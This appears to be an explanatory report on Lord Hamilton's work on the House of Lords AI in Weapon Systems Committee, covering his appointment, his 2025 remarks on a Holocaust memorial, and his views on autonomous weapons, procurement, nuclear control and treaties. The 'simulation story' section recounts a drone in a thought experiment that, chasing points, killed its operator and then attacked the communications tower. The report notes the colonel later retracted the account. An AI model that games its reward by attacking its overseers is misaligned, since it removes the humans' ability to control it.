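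The other motions of 31 January also suggest that experience as a defence minister counted. They appointed Lord Soames of Fletching to the International Relations and Defence Committee and Lord Robathan to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. Both are Conservatives who had held Hamilton's old post of armed forces minister, Soames from 1994 to 1997 and Robathan from 2012 to 2013. Lord Robertson of Port Ellen, a former Labour defence secretary, also joined the International Relations and Defence Committee.

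The year's other inquiries also had members with careers in the relevant field. The committee on schools included Baroness Blower, a former general secretary of the National Union of Teachers, and the committee on primary and community care included Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, a doctor.

All this is good evidence that a defence background helped, but it does not explain why Hamilton in particular was chosen. He had left the Ministry of Defence 30 years earlier, and other Conservative peers had more recent experience of it. Lord Lancaster of Kimbolton, for example, had been armed forces minister until 2019. Hamilton's availability may have counted in his favour, since Soames and Robathan were joining other committees and the *Companion* advises members to sit on only one permanent investigative committee at a time. But many other peers were also free, and the advice does not cover temporary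 committees. Clement-Jones joined both this committee and the Industry and Regulators Committee on the same day.

A defence career was clearly not required either. Clement-Jones had a claim to a place because he had proposed the inquiry, and three of that year's four lead proposers got seats on the committees they had asked for. Grocott had worked in party management and, like Hamilton, had been parliamentary private secretary to a prime minister. Hodgson had served on the National Security Strategy committee, but in the 2024 debate she counted herself among the members who were "probably less informed". Camrose and Fairfax had no ministerial experience of defence, so the Conservatives evidently did not reserve their places for former defence ministers.

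The public statements that come closest to explaining Hamilton's appointment are about the committee as a whole. Gardiner told the House in December 2022 that the four inquiries would make excellent use of members' backgrounds. This echoed the first of the Liaison Committee's criteria, which were for choosing subjects, not individual members. While the inquiry was under way, Lisvane wrote in the PoliticsHome article *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare* that his 13 members had "a remarkable range of relevant knowledge and experience". He named none of them, and a chair would be expected to praise his committee.

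Hamilton told the Lords in April 2024 that he was very glad to have been on the committee. He mentioned that he had once been responsible for some of the ministry's procurement, but did not connect this with his appointment.

Hamilton is not the only member whose selection is unexplained. Houghton is perhaps the easiest choice on the list to understand, because he had been the professional head of the armed forces and was advising three companies with an interest in military AI. Yet UK Parliament's *Lord Houghton of Richmond* gives only his role and the dates of his membership, as Parliament does for Hamilton. The Lords does not normally publish its reasons for choosing one member over another, and the discussions between whips that might explain the choices are private.

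### Since the committee

On 4 March 2025, during a debate on a proposed Holocaust memorial beside Parliament, Hamilton said that Britain's Jewish community "has an awful lot of money" and should pay for the memorial itself, and that Jewish people "have property everywhere" (Parallel Parliament, *Holocaust Memorial Bill*). A Conservative spokesman called the remarks "flagrantly antisemitic", and Hamilton withdrew them the next day, saying he had not meant them to be antisemitic; the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, resisted calls to suspend him (BBC, *Tory peer apologises for Holocaust memorial comment*). On 10 March he apologised unreservedly to the House for what he called "grossly insensitive" comments (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

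He kept his seat, and UK Parliament still listed him as a current member of the Lords in August 2026.

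## What did he argue about AI in weapons?

Hamilton wanted Britain to adopt AI in its weapons because he thought it would save soldiers' lives and that Britain's enemies would adopt it anyway. He expected nothing from new international law, and the only firm limit he proposed was human control of nuclear weapons. He argued this in a short speech on 19 April 2024, when the Lords debated the committee's report (Hansard 2024). At the 2023 hearings he had mostly asked questions, many of them leading, and he returned to several of them in the speech.

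The committee had published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It accepted that British forces would use AI. Lord Lisvane, the chair, told the Lords that the government should lead international efforts to regulate autonomous weapons, adopt a working definition of them, keep humans in control throughout a weapon's life, and make its procurement fit for AI. In UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee warned that fixing procurement might take "revolutionary change". Ministers welcomed the report in the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), but Lisvane complained that they would not adopt a definition or commit to an international agreement. Hamilton had signed the report and supported its general direction, though on international law he was closer to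 the government than to Lisvane.

### The risk of falling behind

Hamilton told the Lords that Britain trained its troops superbly but had bought their equipment badly for years, "even in the days when I was responsible for some of it". He argued that AI was now essential equipment, and that Britain would be at a serious disadvantage if its enemies adopted it enthusiastically and Britain did not.

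At the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's hearing on 20 April 2023, Hamilton asked about the arms race and whether the Ministry of Defence was disowning autonomous weapons in public while developing them anyway. Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer then working for Fujitsu, said the ministry was instead doing less with AI than its public statements suggested. Dear could not name one major AI project that had significantly changed how British forces fought. Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, agreed that there was an arms race, but warned against projecting Western fears onto China and noted that Russia's forces had proved weaker than expected in Ukraine. Payne's points weaken the case for hurrying, but they do not refute Hamilton's argument, which requires only one capable enemy.

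Earl Attlee, a Conservative who was not on the committee, gave a more concrete version of the argument in the 2024 debate. In Ukraine, he said, both sides would try to jam the links between drones and their operators. A drone that can choose its own target keeps working without the link, so an army fighting for survival will use one if it can. But he also described how this could go wrong. A drone might find enemy tanks parked in the open, with the crews sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. A competent officer who had read the intelligence reports would realise that the unit had given up, but the drone might attack it.

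Hamilton did want evidence that new weapons would do the job better than existing ones. On 20 April he asked Dear whether they could pass a test showing this, partly because he feared that bad publicity could end the whole project. Dear said they could. Testers would put people and machines through the same scenarios in a simulator and count how often each attacked the wrong target or failed to attack the right one. Dear had already argued that if the machines made fewer errors of both kinds, it would be unethical not to give them the authority. He accepted that the public would probably still react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to a person's.

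Payne pointed out that some AI weapons will do things no human does, such as operating as a swarm of 10,000 aircraft, so testers will have no human score to compare them with. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics and a founding member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 8 June that no simulator could reproduce all the surprises of a battlefield. He described US marines in Afghanistan who were about to shoot a group of insurgents, noticed that they were carrying a coffin, and let them pass. An autonomous weapon would probably have killed them, he said, and if its makers trained it to spare people with coffins, all insurgents would carry coffins.

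### Research and procurement

Hamilton also told the Lords that defence was now benefiting from American technology companies because they were spending so much. In the past, he said, companies had hoped to find civilian uses for taxpayer-funded defence research.

Lord Browne, the former Labour defence secretary, had taken a different view on 20 April 2023, saying that when he last looked, 80 per cent of research and development in the field was publicly funded. Dear replied that the budgets of large companies far exceeded those of governments. In the 2024 debate Lord Stevens of Birmingham, a crossbencher, supported Hamilton with new figures from Stanford University showing that the vast majority of AI research was in the private sector. The defence minister, the Earl of Minto, said the ministry had spent just over £54 million on AI research in the last financial year.

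If the technology comes from outside, the ministry has to buy it well, and Hamilton's approach to procurement is open to doubt. On 7 September 2023 he told ministers that the procurement reforms of his day had called for setting a requirement and keeping to it, but that this had never happened because the armed forces kept interfering. He worried that discussing new ideas with small companies would add cost and delay. James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that he would rather accept a weapon that met about 70 per cent of the requirement and improve it in service. That seems a better fit for AI, since the software would probably change before the ministry had finished buying it. Hamilton had met the same problem in 1987, when he admitted that new technology could upset a fixed-price contract.

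### Phalanx and the campaigners

Hamilton's main example of a useful autonomous weapon was Phalanx, the automatic gun on Royal Navy ships. At the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 27 April 2023, he asked Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, a member of Stop Killer Robots, whether she would scrap it. She said the campaign wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Hamilton replied that an attacking aircraft would have a person in it. When Lisvane pressed her, Coyle said she would ban Phalanx if it was targeting humans, but later in the session she said she had misspoken. She would regulate Phalanx but not ban it, because it operates within a strictly defined time and space, its operators can switch it off, and it does not learn.

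Richard Moyes, who coordinated Stop Killer Robots, agreed on 8 June that missile defences need not be scrapped, and Sharkey said of such systems, "We need that protection." On 29 June Hamilton asked whether the campaign resembled the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and wanted Britain to give up all its autonomous weapons unilaterally. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who had left Google over its work on a military AI project, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the campaign was "certainly not asking anybody to get rid of their missile defence". Hamilton said he had thought that the campaign's name "meant what it said on the tin", and that he was happy with the answer.

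Yet in 2024 he told the Lords that he did not understand why so many of these people had appeared before the committee. At least five witnesses with ties to the campaign had appeared in the three sessions. Lord Houghton, the former chief of the defence staff, also complained about "technical doom-mongers" among the experts. Hamilton correctly reported that the campaigners had exempted Phalanx. But he warned against wanting to stop "all lethal robots", although they had told him they did not want to do that, and he did not mention what they did want to ban.

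The proposed ban was chiefly on weapons that target people. On 8 June, Moyes had mentioned sentry guns on the Korean border that could do this automatically, although he said nobody was using them that way. Hamilton asked whether he would still ban them if North Korea developed an identical system. Moyes said he would. He conceded that the guns had a military use, as anti-personnel landmines do, but thought it dehumanising for machines to reduce people to data and process them for killing. He also feared that civilians would be left responsible for keeping out of the danger zone, and thought it easier to set a limit now than after armies had adopted the weapons. Hamilton did not pursue the point, then or in his speech.

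Phalanx does little to settle that argument, because a missile flying at a ship is unusually easy to recognise. James Black of RAND Europe, a research institute, contrasted this on 20 April with a crowded city, where a weapon might have to judge from people's faces whether they were a threat. Nolan added that the operators of defensive systems are usually beside the weapon and can look out of the window. Sharkey gave the example of MANTIS, a German gun that shoots down mortar shells. He said that, according to its manufacturer, it could also locate the mortar. If it then fired back automatically, nobody would have checked whether the mortar was in a village.

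Phalanx also shows why the committee wanted a definition. Hamilton called it an autonomous weapon system already in use. Cartlidge told the committee that it was only partly autonomous, because a commanding officer has to decide to turn it on, and that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Both descriptions are defensible. Browne spent his whole speech in the 2024 debate on this problem. He argued that the government could hardly regulate weapons it would not define, and cited a witness's concern that unscrupulous states could develop them without calling them autonomous. Minto replied that a definition would not strengthen the lawful use of these weapons, and that hostile states could use one to constrain the research of responsible countries. Hamilton did not mention the definition in his speech, although it would determine whether Phalanx, his main example, counted as autonomous.

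### The simulation story

Hamilton told the Lords about a newspaper report of an American AI system that had gone wrong on a simulator, killed its operator and then blown itself up. The committee asked the United States about it and was told it had never happened. Hamilton said the denial "might be true—who knows?"

Lord Hamilton treated the story as an open question in April 2024, ten months after its source had corrected it. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator refused permission to attack, the drone killed the operator, and when its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. In the colonel's version the drone did not blow itself up. In early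 June the colonel told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run it, though he considered the outcome plausible.

He used the story to argue that armed forces should share the lessons of accidents, as airlines do. The idea is sensible whether or not the story is true, but Britain is not especially open. Browne had pointed out at the 8 June hearing that Britain published nothing about its legal reviews of new weapons.

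Hamilton also concluded that the Americans must have sent the system back to its manufacturers and told them to stop making such mistakes. He had put a similar idea to officials in September 2023. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior civil servant, said only that the ministry would take appropriate action. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes said that the forces would stop using all similar systems until they had found the cause. In the colonel's scenario, sending the drone back might not have been enough, because nothing in it had broken. Its trainers had given it a score to pursue, and the operator was hindering that pursuit.

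### Nuclear weapons

Hamilton said that Britain must "unilaterally" ensure that human control remained an element in the use of nuclear weapons, because machines could easily go wrong. This is slightly at odds with his question about the Korean guns, which implied that a ban made little sense once the other side had the weapon. Payne had suggested a reason for treating the cases differently. A nuclear missile is in flight for about 20 minutes, which leaves some time for a human to make a decision with enormous consequences, while a ship's crew under missile attack has almost none.

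Lisvane wanted Britain to go further and lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. He accepted that AI could improve early warning, but he argued that it would also shorten the time for decisions, that an enemy could hack it or poison its training data, and that people might mistake its statistical correlations for facts. The government agreed to keep humans in control but would not commit to removing AI entirely. Hamilton said he shared Lisvane's concern about leaving everything to machines, but he asked only for what the government had already promised.

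### International law

The committee had called for an effective international agreement on autonomous weapons. Lisvane said this could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarified how international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applied to these weapons. Hamilton admitted in the debate that he perhaps ought to support the call for an agreement more than he did, because he had signed the report. He said he was "absolutely certain that nothing whatever is going to happen on this front".

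His doubts went back to the first hearings. On 20 April 2023 he asked whether regulation had any relevance when the technology moved so fast. Payne was also sceptical, though he said this made him uncomfortable. States could not easily agree on what counted as AI, which the forces used for everything from weapons to pensions. AI development is harder for inspectors to find than a uranium enrichment plant, because it needs only computers and scientists in a warehouse. If AI gives a large military advantage, every state also has a strong reason to cheat.

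A week later Hamilton told Coyle that new law was pointless without China, Russia and the United States, and that nothing had changed since a Lords committee raised the subject in 2018. She disagreed, citing a joint statement by more than 70 states in October 2022. When he asked whether Russia had a veto, she explained that the Geneva talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, worked by consensus, so any state could block them. Supporters of new law were therefore looking elsewhere, and *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, a paper from Article 36, the campaign group that Moyes ran, describes how they began to prepare a resolution for the UN General Assembly that autumn.

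On 29 June Hamilton asked whether any treaty could be viable without Russia. Taniel Yusef, a Cambridge researcher who also worked for the British campaign, said it could. She argued that if a law were useless whenever someone might break it, all law would be useless. Many states had stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but Coyle had said in April that she thought the treaties had still stigmatised the weapons and changed behaviour.

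The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher, sided with Hamilton in the 2024 debate. He feared that countries which ignored humanitarian law would use it to "shackle" those which obeyed it. He cited the cluster munitions treaty, which one of Britain's allies had not signed. But Erroll said he supported the treaty, so he evidently thought some rules were worth following even if other countries did not follow them. Stevens was also cautious about regulation and preferred a non-binding 2023 declaration, which more than 50 countries had endorsed, though Russia and China had not.

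Minto went further than Hamilton, who thought there would be no agreement. Minto said existing law already covered these weapons and that a swift new agreement "would be a gift to our adversaries". Lord Clement-Jones had asked how new law would threaten Britain's defence interests, and Minto answered that states which ignored the law could use a definition against those which respected it.

Hamilton's forecast was already a little too strong when he made it. As Clement-Jones reminded the House, the UN had passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, with British support, although the resolution only began consultations. Hamilton's view of the major powers was better founded. Coyle herself had told the committee that Russia was the main country blocking consensus in Geneva, and that the United States usually preferred non-binding guidance. The UN Secretary-General wanted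 states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but Minto made clear that Britain would not press for one.
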